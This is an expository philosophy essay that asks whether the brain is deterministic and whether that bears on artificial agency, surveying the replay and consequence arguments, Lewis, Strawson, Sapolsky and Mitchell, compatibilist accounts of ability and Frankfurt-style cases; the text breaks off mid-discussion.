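# Is the human brain deterministic, and does that matter for whether artificial minds can have genuine agency?

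## The argument that the same brain with the same inputs would act the same

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If it is true, the state of the world in 1900 settled everything that anyone now alive will do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people in such a world choose freely. A programmed computer moves from one step to the next by fixed rules, and people now use computers to run AI systems that pursue goals. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Whether such a system can be an agent depends in part on whether determinism rules out agency, and human brains may be deterministic too.

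In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the computer scientist Alan Turing observed that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined". He suggested two ways to reconcile these. The human feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will but be unable to show it through their behaviour. In the second case, a machine that imitated a person would be a sham, however good the imitation. Turing said he did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

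### The replay argument and its two uses

A common argument takes the view that the feeling is an illusion. Imagine starting a person's life again from conception, with the same body, the same upbringing, and the same sights and sounds in the same order. Surely the same brain would reach the same decisions. Premise by premise, this replay argument runs as follows:

1. People's choices are the work of their brains, and brains are physical systems.
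2. A physical system that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs always produces the same outputs.
3. So a brain started again from conception with the same inputs would make every choice it made the first time.
4. A person who would make the same choice in every replay could not have chosen otherwise.
5. A choice is free only if the person could have chosen otherwise.
6. So no human choice is free.

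The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne defends something close to this argument in *Free Will* (2014), where he calls the brain "a computer made of meat" and concludes that "we can never do otherwise". Starting the argument at conception is more characteristic of the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who traces a single act back through the recent history of the neurons involved to adolescence, childhood, the fetal environment and the genes in Harvard Gazette's *You did it of your own free will* (2024).

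The claim that the replayed brain would choose the same, and the steps leading to it, are statements about nature, and experiments can bear on them. The step from there to a lack of freedom is philosophical. *Robert Sapolsky Is Wrong* (2023), an opinion piece in Quillette, argues that Sapolsky never states this step, and that the biological mechanisms he lists count against freedom only if a determined event cannot be a free one. Sapolsky does offer a definition on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, where he says that free will would be a brain producing behaviour "completely free of every influence that came before". That definition makes the replay argument unnecessary, because a brain whose history only raised or lowered the odds of each choice would also fail to meet it.

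In his blog post *The no-free-will experiment, avec video* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), Coyne considers the proposal that free will consists of weighing many factors before acting. He is not convinced, because computers also take in many inputs and produce a single result. Used this way, the replay argument denies free choice to both people and machines.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's description of a human being as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them "a mindless mechanism", with no extra ingredient. List argues that anyone who grants free will to such a being has to accept that an AI system's mechanical make-up does not by itself rule out free will. Applied to determinism, this becomes the parity argument that if determinism does not rule out agency in humans, it cannot by itself rule out agency in machines.

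Both uses of the argument assume that determinism has the same implications for humans and machines. One side is sure that computers do not choose freely and concludes that people do not either. The other is sure that people are agents and concludes that determinism does not rule out agency in computers. The parity argument answers only the objection to machine agency from determinism, and it has no force for anyone who thinks that human brains are not deterministic.

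### What determinism does and does not involve

*Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaks determinism into three requirements. The world must have a well-defined state at any given time, there must be laws of nature that are true at all places and times, and the complete state at one time together with the laws must logically entail every later state. Indeterminism is the view that more than one outcome can follow the same complete state.

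A single exception anywhere makes determinism false, so whether it is strictly true matters less for freedom than one might expect. Hoefer imagines a world in which particles appear without cause, but only once every thousand years in a region a thousand light years in radius. That world is indeterministic, but its inhabitants would have the same worries about their freedom as people in a deterministic world.

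A deterministic system can be unpredictable, though people often equate determinism with predictability, partly because of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1820 pictured an intelligence able to calculate the whole future from the present. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting states grow quickly, even when every step is determined. On an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle, two balls that set off in almost the same direction will follow very different paths after several bounces off the obstacle, though Newton's laws fix both paths exactly. The neuroscientist Christof Koch gives the example of Pluto in Scientific American's *How Physics and Neuroscience Dictate Your "Free" Will*. Pluto's orbit is chaotic, so astronomers cannot say on which side of the sun it will be in ten million years, but they have no doubt that gravity will determine its position. Prediction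 also doesn't require determinism. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know what he likes, and they need no opinion about physics to do so.

Predictability does change whether an observer sees an agent. In Antikythera's *Other Minds*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas retells a classic observation by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, she put it back and repeated the check, dozens of times over. The wasp looks purposeful until the observer learns that her routine is fixed. But Agüera y Arcas remarks that the difference lies in the observer's mind, and that in some sense "we are all 'just running programs'".

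Fatalism is the doctrine that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Under determinism, what people do is among the causes of what happens. A patient's recovery may be determined by the past and still happen because she took the medicine. Coyne relies on this difference in *Determinism doesn't mean that you can't change your behavior* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), answering readers who ask why a determinist bothers to persuade anybody. He argues that evolution and experience have wired brains to change their behaviour when they learn something to their advantage, and that they can learn from arguments.

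Physicalism, the view that everything is physical, including minds, leaves open whether physical laws are deterministic. Koch treats the brain as a physical organ but thinks nobody can rule out that quantum randomness makes behaviour indeterminate. Evolution could even favour circuits that exploit such randomness, since a housefly that turns abruptly at random might escape a predator. Coyne infers from the lack of evidence for a mind separate from the brain that we can never do otherwise, "excepting any quantum indeterminacy" in the neurons. That exception matters more than he allows. If quantum events sometimes change a decision, the premise that the same brain with the same inputs would always act the same is false. He could reply that chance makes a decision no freer, but that is a different argument.

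Determinism also differs from the claim that the brain is a computer. Turing pointed out that a digital computer can imitate any machine of a very wide class, so if brains belong to that class, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. This requires the behaviour of brains to be calculable in principle, which, he mentioned, the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum grounds. Conversely, a computer need not be deterministic. Turing suggested making one depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes that he declined to say that a random element gives a machine free will. The likely reason is that the machine would not control where the wheel stopped, even though the wheel could have stopped elsewhere.

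### Three meanings of "the same inputs"

Much of the replay argument's appeal comes from the vagueness of "same inputs". Loosely, the phrase means the same genes and similar surroundings. Biologists can test this version by raising genetically identical animals in standard conditions. If the animals turn out different, then genes and surroundings, as biologists describe them, do not fix behaviour. This result would not refute determinism, since the animals may have differed in countless unmeasured details from the start. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Determined*, the influences Sapolsky lists include genes, fetal environment, parents' socioeconomic status and this morning's hormone levels. These are mostly coarse influences. The reviewer stresses that Sapolsky's conclusion is a metaphysical claim that behaviour is determined, and no number of coarse influences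 can establish that.

On a stricter reading, the brain must start in the same microstate, down to the arrangement of every molecule, and have the same sensory history. Nobody can restart a person this way. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones*, a report of a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives one reason, which is that quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a quantum state, so no scan could capture a brain perfectly. The evidence therefore has to come from smaller systems under tight control and from measurements of noise in neurons. For example, Hoefer cites work on coin tosses in which precise control of the starting conditions produced identical results.

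A living brain, though, is never as isolated as a coin in a laboratory. Heat, vibration and blood chemistry affect it without passing through the senses, so two runs that start from the same brain microstate and have the same sights and sounds could diverge even in a fully deterministic world. When two runs diverge, the cause may be real chance or a hidden difference that chaos has magnified. Finer measurement can sometimes distinguish the two. In Hoefer's billiard-table example, the ball's motion looks random if we record only which quarter of the table it occupies every thirty seconds, but not if we record its position to within two centimetres every tenth of a second.

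Coyne himself intends the strictest reading, on which everything is the same. He imagines rewinding your life to the moment of a decision, with "all the molecules in the universe aligned in the same way" (quoted on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking, 2012). The whole universe must be included because distant things can influence a decision. In Hoefer's example, a woman looks up, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside. A month earlier, the star's light had not yet reached the solar system, so the state of the solar system at that time could not by itself have determined her decision.

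In *Am I unsophisticated about free will?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), Coyne reports the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's objection that this idea of free will is empirically untestable. Pigliucci is right that nobody can rewind the universe. Also, on the strictest reading, the claim that the replay must always come out the same is determinism itself, so it cannot be evidence for determinism. Only fundamental physics bears on the claim, and the evidence there is indirect. Many physicists read quantum mechanics as a theory of irreducible chance. But David Bohm's 1952 version is deterministic, and Hoefer notes that it matches the predictions of the standard non-relativistic theory, although no one has yet extended it into a full replacement for the quantum field theories of particle physics.

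### Agency, free will and moral responsibility

The replay argument's conclusion is about free choice, but people easily mistake it for a conclusion about agency. Coyne encourages this when he writes of the "illusion of agency". Agency is the capacity to act for goals on the basis of representations of the world. Agüera y Arcas describes how Portia, a jumping spider about a centimetre long, stalks other spiders by taking detours of up to an hour, during which it may lose sight of its prey. Even if the spider took the same detour in every perfect replay, it would still be hunting, so the replay argument doesn't show that it lacks agency.

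Free will is the control over one's choices that philosophers usually think moral responsibility requires. People are morally responsible for what they do if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. The dispute is sharpest over basic desert, which means deserving praise or blame just for having acted knowingly, whether or not the praise or blame does any good. Coyne rejects desert but still supports punishment to deter crime, reform offenders and remove dangerous people from society.

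List uses "free will" in a thinner sense that requires three things: goal-directed action based on states such as beliefs and desires; alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action the agent can take; and control, meaning that the agent's beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. It does not require consciousness. He thinks great apes plausibly qualify, though they largely lack the moral cognition that responsibility needs. A thermostat does not qualify, because saying it chooses explains nothing that a mechanical account leaves out. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise sorts agency into levels, and philosophical discussions of morality and free will typically assume the fourth. An AI system could therefore pursue goals without deserving blame for anything, and proof that it is deterministic would not show that it has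 no goals.

### Where philosophers stand

Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Many compatibilists tie freedom to reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. A deterministic brain could have this capacity.

Incompatibilism is the view that free will and determinism cannot both be true. Libertarianism, unrelated to the political view of the same name, combines incompatibilism with the claim that people have free will. Libertarians therefore hold that determinism is false.

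Free-will scepticism is the view that no one has the free will that basic desert requires. Some sceptics rely on a formal argument that free will is incompatible with determinism because nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature. Others add that chance would not give people this free will either.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which List cites, almost 60% of respondents favoured compatibilism, about 19% favoured libertarianism and 11% held that there is no free will. A survey cannot settle the question, but most respondents reject the inference from "determined" to "unfree" on which the replay argument depends. Compatibilists can accept the parity argument as it stands. Libertarians can resist it by holding that human choices are undetermined and a computer's are not. Sceptics about free will can accept it as an argument about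 agency while denying that people have free will.

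## The case that no one is free, human or machine

A compatibilist can accept that a replayed brain would make the same choice every time and still hold that the person could have chosen otherwise. Sceptics about free will therefore need an argument that determinism rules out the ability to choose otherwise. The best known is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen published in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975). If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events long before our birth. We have no say over either of these, so we seem to have no say over what follows from them. Van Inwagen recalls in *Thinking about Free Will* that journals kept rejecting the argument because referees thought its conclusion was plainly false.

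### The consequence argument line by line

The version that philosophers discuss most comes from van Inwagen's 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*. It uses an operator, N, where Np means "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". Two rules govern the operator, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* explains:

- Alpha: if p is logically necessary (written □p), infer Np.
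- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

The arrow means "if ... then". Let H be the complete state of the world at some moment before there were any people, and let L be all the laws of nature taken together. P can be any truth, for instance that a certain voter kept her hand down at a meeting. The derivation takes seven lines:

1. □((H & L) → P). This is determinism: the past and the laws together logically entail P.
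2. □(H → (L → P)). This rearranges line 1.
3. N(H → (L → P)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NH. This is a premise: no one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. This is a premise: no one has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So the voter had no choice about keeping her hand down. Because P can be any truth, the same seven-line argument applies to every other human act and to whatever a computer prints.

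The past and the laws need not be logically necessary for the premises in lines 4 and 6 to be true. The universe could have begun differently, but nobody can do anything about how it did begin. Alpha also seems true, since nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. The argument depends mostly on Beta, which van Inwagen supported with examples. If no one has a choice about whether the sun will explode, and no one has a choice about whether life on earth will end if it does, then surely no one has a choice about whether life on earth will end.

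In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. They showed that Alpha and Beta together yield a rule called agglomeration, which leads from Np and Nq to N(p & q). It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then both, so Alpha lets us put N in front of that sentence, and applying Beta twice gives N(p & q). Their counterexample is a fair coin that nobody tosses, though somebody could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q "the coin does not land tails". Nobody can choose to make a fair coin land heads, so Np is true, and Nq is true for the same reason. But N(p & q) is false, because anyone who tossed the coin would have made it land one way or the other. Agglomeration is therefore invalid, and since Alpha seems beyond doubt, Beta must be invalid too.

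*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) points out that the counterexample fails and Beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. On that theory, either the untossed coin would have landed heads if tossed or it would have landed tails. Whichever is true, somebody could have brought about that result by tossing it, so p and q cannot both be beyond everyone's choice.

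Van Inwagen conceded the point and changed the operator. He now calls a truth untouchable if no human being has ever been able to do anything such that, had they done it, the truth *might* have been false. The coin might have landed heads if someone had tossed it, so "the coin does not land heads" is not untouchable, and the counterexample disappears. After his first mistake, he was much less confident that the revised Beta was valid. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) proves that it is, using only a few widely accepted principles about counterfactuals. It shows that if p and "if p then q" would both still be true whatever anyone did, then q would also still be true whatever anyone did.

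Hausmann leaves open whether the premises are true, and van Inwagen does so in part. In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), van Inwagen restates the argument in terms of possible worlds and grants that his assumptions about the past and the laws of nature are substantive metaphysical theses. He defends the assumption about the past, following Carl Ginet's remark that our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past", but leaves the assumption about the laws for another occasion.

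### David Lewis on breaking the laws

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis had attacked the argument's claim about the laws, in a paper that van Inwagen calls the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism. Lewis imagines that determinism is true and that he kept his hand down at a department meeting, though he was able to raise it. If he had raised it, either the remote past or the laws would have been different. Saying that he was able to raise it therefore seems to credit him with an incredible power over the past or the laws.

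Lewis answers that two abilities are easily confused here. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, calls them weak and strong:

- Someone has the weak ability if she can do something such that, had she done it, some event would have broken an actual law, though neither her act nor anything it caused would have done so.
- Someone has the strong ability if she can do something that would itself break a law, or cause an event that did.

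Throwing a stone faster than light would take the strong ability, which Lewis agrees nobody has, but raising a hand takes only the weak one. To work out what would have happened if he had raised his hand, Lewis considers a world exactly like ours until shortly before the decision. Then a tiny event occurs that our laws forbid, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, and everything after it follows our laws until the hand goes up. The event is a miracle only by our laws, since no event breaks the laws of the world it occurs in. It comes before the hand-raising and helps to cause it, so the hand-raising does not cause the miracle.

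The distinction makes line 6 ambiguous. If NL denies only the strong ability, it is true, but the conclusion does not follow. If it denies the weak ability too, the conclusion follows, but Lewis rejects the premise. Van Inwagen's repaired operator has the second meaning, so it makes the argument valid without giving Lewis any new reason to accept NL. A compatibilist who prefers to keep the laws constant when considering what might have happened can reject line 4 instead, but she then has to say that if the hand had gone up, history would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang.

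Van Inwagen replies that this still credits ordinary people with the ability to perform miracles. Graham (2017), in a review of *Thinking about Free Will*, sides with Lewis, arguing that performing a miracle means making it happen, and Lewis's hand-raiser does not make the earlier event happen. Graham adds a case that doesn't involve determinism. Alice has no desire to press a button and doesn't press it. She says that she could have pressed it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand. So the very recent past would have been different if she had done something she was able to do, and nobody thinks this gives her power over the past.

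Van Inwagen would deny that Alice was able to press the button. He holds that if we see every reason to do one thing and none to do another, we cannot do the other. It follows that at most a small proportion of our choices are free, and that someone who picks up a ringing telephone without thinking could not have let it ring. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism".

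Beebee's objection to Lewis is harder to answer. In her example, she is at a house auction and decides not to raise her hand for one more bid. On Lewis's view, she was able to raise it, because the law-breaking event would have come before the act. But that event could have been her decision to raise her hand. A decision is something she does, so she would then have had the strong ability, which Lewis says nobody has. Beebee traces the problem to Lewis's view of laws. If laws merely summarise the regular patterns in what happens, the weak ability is not mysterious, but nothing rules out the strong one. If laws constrain what happens, they rule out both.

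She returned to the dispute in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, where she defends Lewis against the charge about miracles but argues that he needs a broadly conditional account of ability. On the simplest such account, saying that the voter was able to raise her hand means that she would have raised it if she had tried. Incompatibilists reject such accounts, saying that if determinism is true, a voter who did not try was not able to try. Lewis also outlined his own account, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle reconstruct in *Nihil Obstat*. On their reconstruction, a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is anything that would robustly prevent it.

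Graham calls Lewis's reply decisive. It shows that compatibilists need not claim any power to change the laws, but incompatibilists can make their case without accusing them of that. Incompatibilists can say that we are able to do only what the actual past and laws leave open. This is a natural way to understand our limits, but it is the very claim that compatibilists deny. The consequence argument therefore makes incompatibilism a reasonable position, but not one that everyone must accept. Even a sound version would show only that free will requires determinism to be false, and determinism may well be false.

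### Arguments that do not depend on determinism

"He was not his own father; he was not his own mother," the lawyer Clarence Darrow said of a client in the Leopold and Loeb murder case of 1924. Nor had the boy made himself, and Darrow thought it unjust to make him pay. The philosopher Galen Strawson has developed this plea into an argument that true responsibility is impossible. The underlying regress is easy to state:

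1. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on what they are like: their desires, their character and their ways of weighing things.
2. To be truly responsible for the act, they must be truly responsible for being like that.
3. To be responsible for being like that, they must have chosen it.
4. That choice also depended on what they were like when they made it, so they must have been responsible for that as well.

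Each choice in the series came from a character the person already had. The series either goes back forever, which is impossible in a finite life, or ends in a character that came from heredity and upbringing. The argument does not depend on determinism, because if a chance event in the womb had altered the boy's temperament, he would not have chosen the new temperament either.

The regress also applies to the cases incompatibilists use to explain responsibility. Van Inwagen describes a corrupt middle-aged politician who cannot refuse a safe bribe. Van Inwagen holds him responsible for the deaths of four children in a substandard building, because the politician's free choices as a young man left him with unbreakable corrupt habits. A sceptic will ask why the young man decided as he did, when another young man would have decided differently.

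The usual objection is to the second step. People do make something of themselves, in the ordinary way that they build boats and write books. We credit a boat-builder even though nobody builds a boat from nothing. If true responsibility demands a self made from nothing, that may be a reason to drop the demand. Sceptics reply that they are talking about basic desert. The demand seems excessive when we praise a boat-builder, but less so when the state makes a man suffer because he deserves to, and his defence is that he had no part in becoming someone who would do such a thing.

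The philosopher Derk Pereboom holds that neither determined nor random choices can ground basic desert. If a choice is determined, its causes ultimately lie outside the agent's control, which he argues using cases of one person manipulating another. If it is undetermined, it may begin a new causal chain, but it seems no more under the agent's control than a roulette wheel spinning in her brain. Compatibilists such as A. J. Ayer have used this dilemma to discredit the idea that free agents must be the ultimate sources of their choices, whereas Pereboom keeps that idea and rejects basic desert.

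Libertarians answer that a person's reasons can cause her choice without guaranteeing it, so an undetermined choice is still hers. That gives her more control than pure chance would, but her reasons have earlier causes too, so she is still not their ultimate source. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody counts as free. The philosopher David Botting claims that parallel consequence arguments would make libertarian free will incompatible with indeterminism as well. Van Inwagen finds the arguments on both sides strong and concludes that free will is a mystery, while a sceptic thinks it is simpler to conclude that nobody has it.

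### Sapolsky's biological case and his critics

In *Determined* (2023), Robert Sapolsky argues from biology for the same conclusion. His paper for a symposium on the book in the philosophy journal Teorema, *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (Sapolsky, 2025), restates the case by tracing the causes of a customer's order for chocolate ice cream. The smell of chocolate in the shop may have tipped the choice thirty seconds earlier. A miserable day may have raised her stress hormones, which make people more averse to risk and so less inclined to try a new flavour. Over years, experience enlarges some brain regions and shrinks others. Development from fetal life to late adolescence shapes the frontal cortex, which people need to keep to a diet. Genes code for taste receptors, and whether her ancestors kept animals affects whether her culture regards milk as food for adults.

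Sapolsky grants that a person can choose chocolate because she wants it, knowing what she will get and without being coerced, but he says she cannot choose what she wants. He thinks this matters far more when we judge a life, since circumstances outside our control may have given us the intentions of a saint or a demon. His argument is Strawson's regress with biological causes added. The biology makes those causes vivid, but someone who rejects the second step of the regress can accept every biological fact Sapolsky lists.

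Another contributor, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, thinks the facts do not even show that behaviour is determined. In *Undetermined* (2025) he observes that Sapolsky seems to accept real indeterminacy in quantum physics and argues only that the random events cancel out, or that thermal noise swamps them, before they can affect behaviour. Neurons are also measurably noisy, so one would expect a given input to allow several outputs. Yet Sapolsky insists that in any situation our beliefs, desires and other mental states lead to a single outcome. Mitchell calls this "top-down cognitive determinism" and says no evidence supports it. The studies in *Determined* show only influences, which nobody disputes, and an influence can leave more than one choice open.

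Mitchell also doubts that a brain could settle all its decisions in advance. Courts need judges because a constitution, laws and precedents do not determine the right sentence for every offender. Likewise, circumstances can combine in too many ways for a brain to have weighted every factor beforehand, so people must work out what matters as they go. Mitchell uses this argument in his own theory of free will.

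Sapolsky replies that Mitchell is picturing the wrong kind of machine. A microwave would need a separate setting for every situation, but people, like sea slugs and chimpanzees, generalise. They sort countless situations into categories, such as "don't shove frail old people, unless a car is hurtling at them". Because their history gave them these categories, he argues, it determines their behaviour rather than just influencing it.

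This explains how a finite brain copes with new situations, but not why a noisy brain should produce only one outcome. Even if a person's history supplied all their categories, two actions could still be possible. Sapolsky says that neuronal noise "turns out not to be all that random", because the nervous system regulates when to allow it. He compares it to an acting student improvising within limits set by the teacher, but those limits don't determine what the student will say.

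Mitchell also overreaches when he says that cognition could be deterministic only if the physical processes beneath it were. Engineers get reliable arithmetic out of noisy transistors, and he allows that higher-level constraints could in principle make behaviour determinate. Sapolsky's position is therefore consistent, but his evidence does not establish it. Sapolsky also departs from strict determinism when he denies that the Big Bang settled the future. He denies it because complicated systems are chaotic, but chaos only limits prediction.

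Sapolsky's scepticism does not depend on there being only one possible outcome. The philosopher Mark Balaguer suggests in the symposium that free will could lie in "torn" decisions, in which a person finds two options equally good and nothing beforehand determines which one they choose. Sapolsky doubts that such decisions ever occur, since scientists keep finding hidden biological causes of behaviour, and he asks believers in free will to show how a muscle could move without a cause. He adds that a moral compass based on randomness would be no better than one based on ignorance. If that is right, a noisy brain is no freer than a determined one, and Sapolsky now agrees with Pereboom.

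Mitchell's last objection is that the argument is circular, because it concludes that we aren't free now from the premise that we were never free before. Sapolsky finds it just as circular to say that we choose freely because we earlier chose to become people who would choose this way. The sceptic's argument is not strictly circular, since it starts from an infant who plainly controlled nothing. But it does assume that lack of control passes from each stage of a life to the next, much as Beta passes it from the past to the present. Mitchell points out that people learn self-control and deliberately work on their character. Sapolsky agrees, but asks how they became the kind of people who would do that.

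Three other contributors, Andrew Vonasch, Scott Danielson and Alfred Mele, asked what ordinary people mean by free will. When they described people acting under the influence of genes, neurons, culture and existing tastes, between 79% and 92% of participants said those people had free will. Most said that a person controlled by a drug and a brain implant did not. Sapolsky answers that intuitions are a poor guide, since people once had intuitions in favour of slavery. That is a fair reply about who deserves punishment, but a weaker one about what "free will" means, because most participants evidently did not mean freedom from one's own history.

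### What scepticism implies for machines

The regress argument applies equally to machines and humans. A computer did not make itself. If it rewrote its own goals, it would do so by standards its earlier training had given it, and adding quantum randomness would not make it more deserving of blame. If the argument is sound, neither machines nor humans can have basic desert, regardless of advances in engineering or the facts about neurons. The consequence argument alone does not guarantee this equality, because it leaves open whether humans are free if their brains are indeterministic.

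Sapolsky concludes that "we are all machines", but he distinguishes microwaves from sea slugs and groups people with the sea slugs because they generalise. A neural network also generalises when it correctly labels a photograph unlike any in its training data, so his distinction does not separate the living from the artificial. Being a machine in Sapolsky's sense therefore does not rule out having goals, though generalising does not show that the network has them.

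Sapolsky's own examples in *Determined* suggest that we can have agency without free will, although Mitchell says the book denies that we have even a "shred of agency". In a 1974 experiment that Sapolsky describes, George Ainslie let pigeons peck a lever for a little food at once or hold back for more. About 95% pecked. When Ainslie added a second lever that locked the first, 30% of the birds used it, forcing themselves to wait for the larger reward. Sapolsky sees no need to suppose that the pigeons were conscious of their weakness, and nobody would say that the other 70% deserved punishment, but the birds that used the second lever were still acting to get more food. A sceptic about free will can likewise say that an AI system acts to achieve its goals, and can still favour correcting or restraining it when those goals are harmful, as she would with a person.

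## The case that determinism leaves agency intact

Sceptics about free will can grant that determined creatures pursue goals. Compatibilists claim that such creatures can also have free will, and have tried for centuries to explain what it is. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) raises the case of someone with psychotic hallucinations, who may do just what she wants without obstruction but hardly acts of her own free will. Hobbes's definition also leaves out whether a person could have done otherwise.

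### Could have done otherwise if one had wanted to

David Hume, A. J. Ayer and other compatibilists defended the simple conditional account of ability. On this account, a voter who kept her hand down could have raised it if it is true that she would have raised it had she wanted (or chosen) to. This can be true in a deterministic world. The past may guarantee that she wants to keep her hand down, but the account concerns what would have happened if she had wanted something else. It also distinguishes her from a voter with a paralysed arm, whose hand would have stayed down whatever he wanted.

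But some people cannot want the alternative. In the encyclopedia's example, Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her unable to want to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she pleases. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond puppy, she would have done so, so the account implies that she could have. But she could not have, because she was unable to want to.

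*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) adapts a logical version of the objection from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose that Danielle does not try to pick up the blond puppy, and that if she does not try, she cannot pick it up. It follows that she cannot pick it up, but not that she would fail if she tried. So "she can" and "she would succeed if she tried" do not mean the same thing.

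More recent compatibilists, among them Michael Fara, Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin, treat abilities as dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and its fragility depends on its structure. In the same way, to find out whether the voter was able to raise her hand, we hold fixed whatever in her underlies that ability and ask what she would do in many circumstances where nothing interferes with it. If she raises her hand in enough of them, she was able to raise it on the day she didn't. Danielle fails this test because she lacks the psychological equipment for picking up blond dogs.

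But a person can keep a disposition and still be unable to use it. List mentions a pianist who is generally disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes in an audition and can do little there to play better. When we blame people, we often care about what they could do at the time, and incompatibilists think determinism removes this narrower ability. The dispositional account explains how unexercised abilities are compatible with determinism, but it doesn't show that these are the abilities responsibility needs.

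### Frankfurt's case against alternative possibilities

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, gave compatibilists a way to answer the replay argument by attacking the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. If he is right, the argument's fifth premise, that a choice is free only if the person could have chosen otherwise, loses much of its support.

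Frankfurt begins with threats. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, the threat excuses him. If he acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part in moving him, it does not excuse him, even though he would have given in to it. One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat. Frankfurt therefore adds a second man, Black, who can make defiance impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) uses a version by John Martin Fischer:

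1. Black, a neurosurgeon, secretly puts a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour.
2. The device monitors Jones as he makes up his mind how to vote. If he shows an inclination to choose the Democrat, it will make him choose the Republican and vote accordingly.
3. Jones chooses the Republican for his own reasons, and the device does nothing.
4. Jones could not have chosen or voted otherwise, because the device would have stopped him.
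5. Jones nevertheless seems just as responsible for his vote as he would have been without the device.

Frankfurt argues that Jones's lack of alternatives had nothing to do with why he acted. If Black were absent, everything that led to the vote would be the same. He thinks we accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse because we assume it explains why the person acted. Frankfurt also allows a programmed machine or blind natural forces to take Black's place.

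Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones still had one alternative. He could have failed to choose the Republican *on his own*, in which case the device would have made him do it. Fischer calls such possibilities "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they matter. In that alternative Jones would only have come under Black's control, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for what he actually did.

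Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raise a more serious objection. The device must respond to some earlier sign of what Jones will choose, such as an inclination towards one party. If an inclination towards the Republican guarantees that he will choose the Republican, then an earlier cause determined his choice, and incompatibilists have no reason to agree that he is responsible. If the inclination doesn't guarantee this, Jones could have shown it and still chosen the Democrat, so he did have an alternative. Either way, incompatibilists need not accept that Jones is responsible without having an alternative.

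Frankfurt had partly anticipated this. He imagines that Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Frankfurt says Black can rely on the twitch without assuming that earlier events determined it. The example therefore doesn't require Jones's distant past to determine his choice, but a libertarian who wants the choice itself to be undetermined will still ask whether the twitch guarantees it.

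Fischer replies by accepting the deterministic version, without insisting that Jones is responsible in it. He argues that if Jones is not responsible, Black's device cannot be the reason, because it had no effect on him. He concludes that a lack of alternatives does not by itself remove responsibility. Incompatibilists can agree that the device did not affect Jones's responsibility and say that the earlier cause had already removed his alternatives by producing his choice.

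Derk Pereboom, the sceptic about basic desert, tries to construct a case without determinism. Joe is inclined to claim an illegal tax deduction. He will decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether the reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe choose to evade the tax if it detected such a reason occurring to him. None does, and he chooses to evade the tax without the device intervening. Joe could not have chosen to pay, since he would first have had to think of the reason, and the device would then have intervened. The case does not rely on a prior sign that guarantees Joe's choice, but he could still have thought of the moral reason. Incompatibilists may say that this possibility was a sufficient alternative, at least if it was up to him whether to think harder.

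Alfred Mele and David Robb describe a case that needs no sign. In it, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will cause him to choose the Republican at a certain moment, unless he makes that choice on his own then. For this to work, the process must block every path in the brain that leads to another choice. Critics answer that a brain with only one open path is hardly different from a deterministic one.

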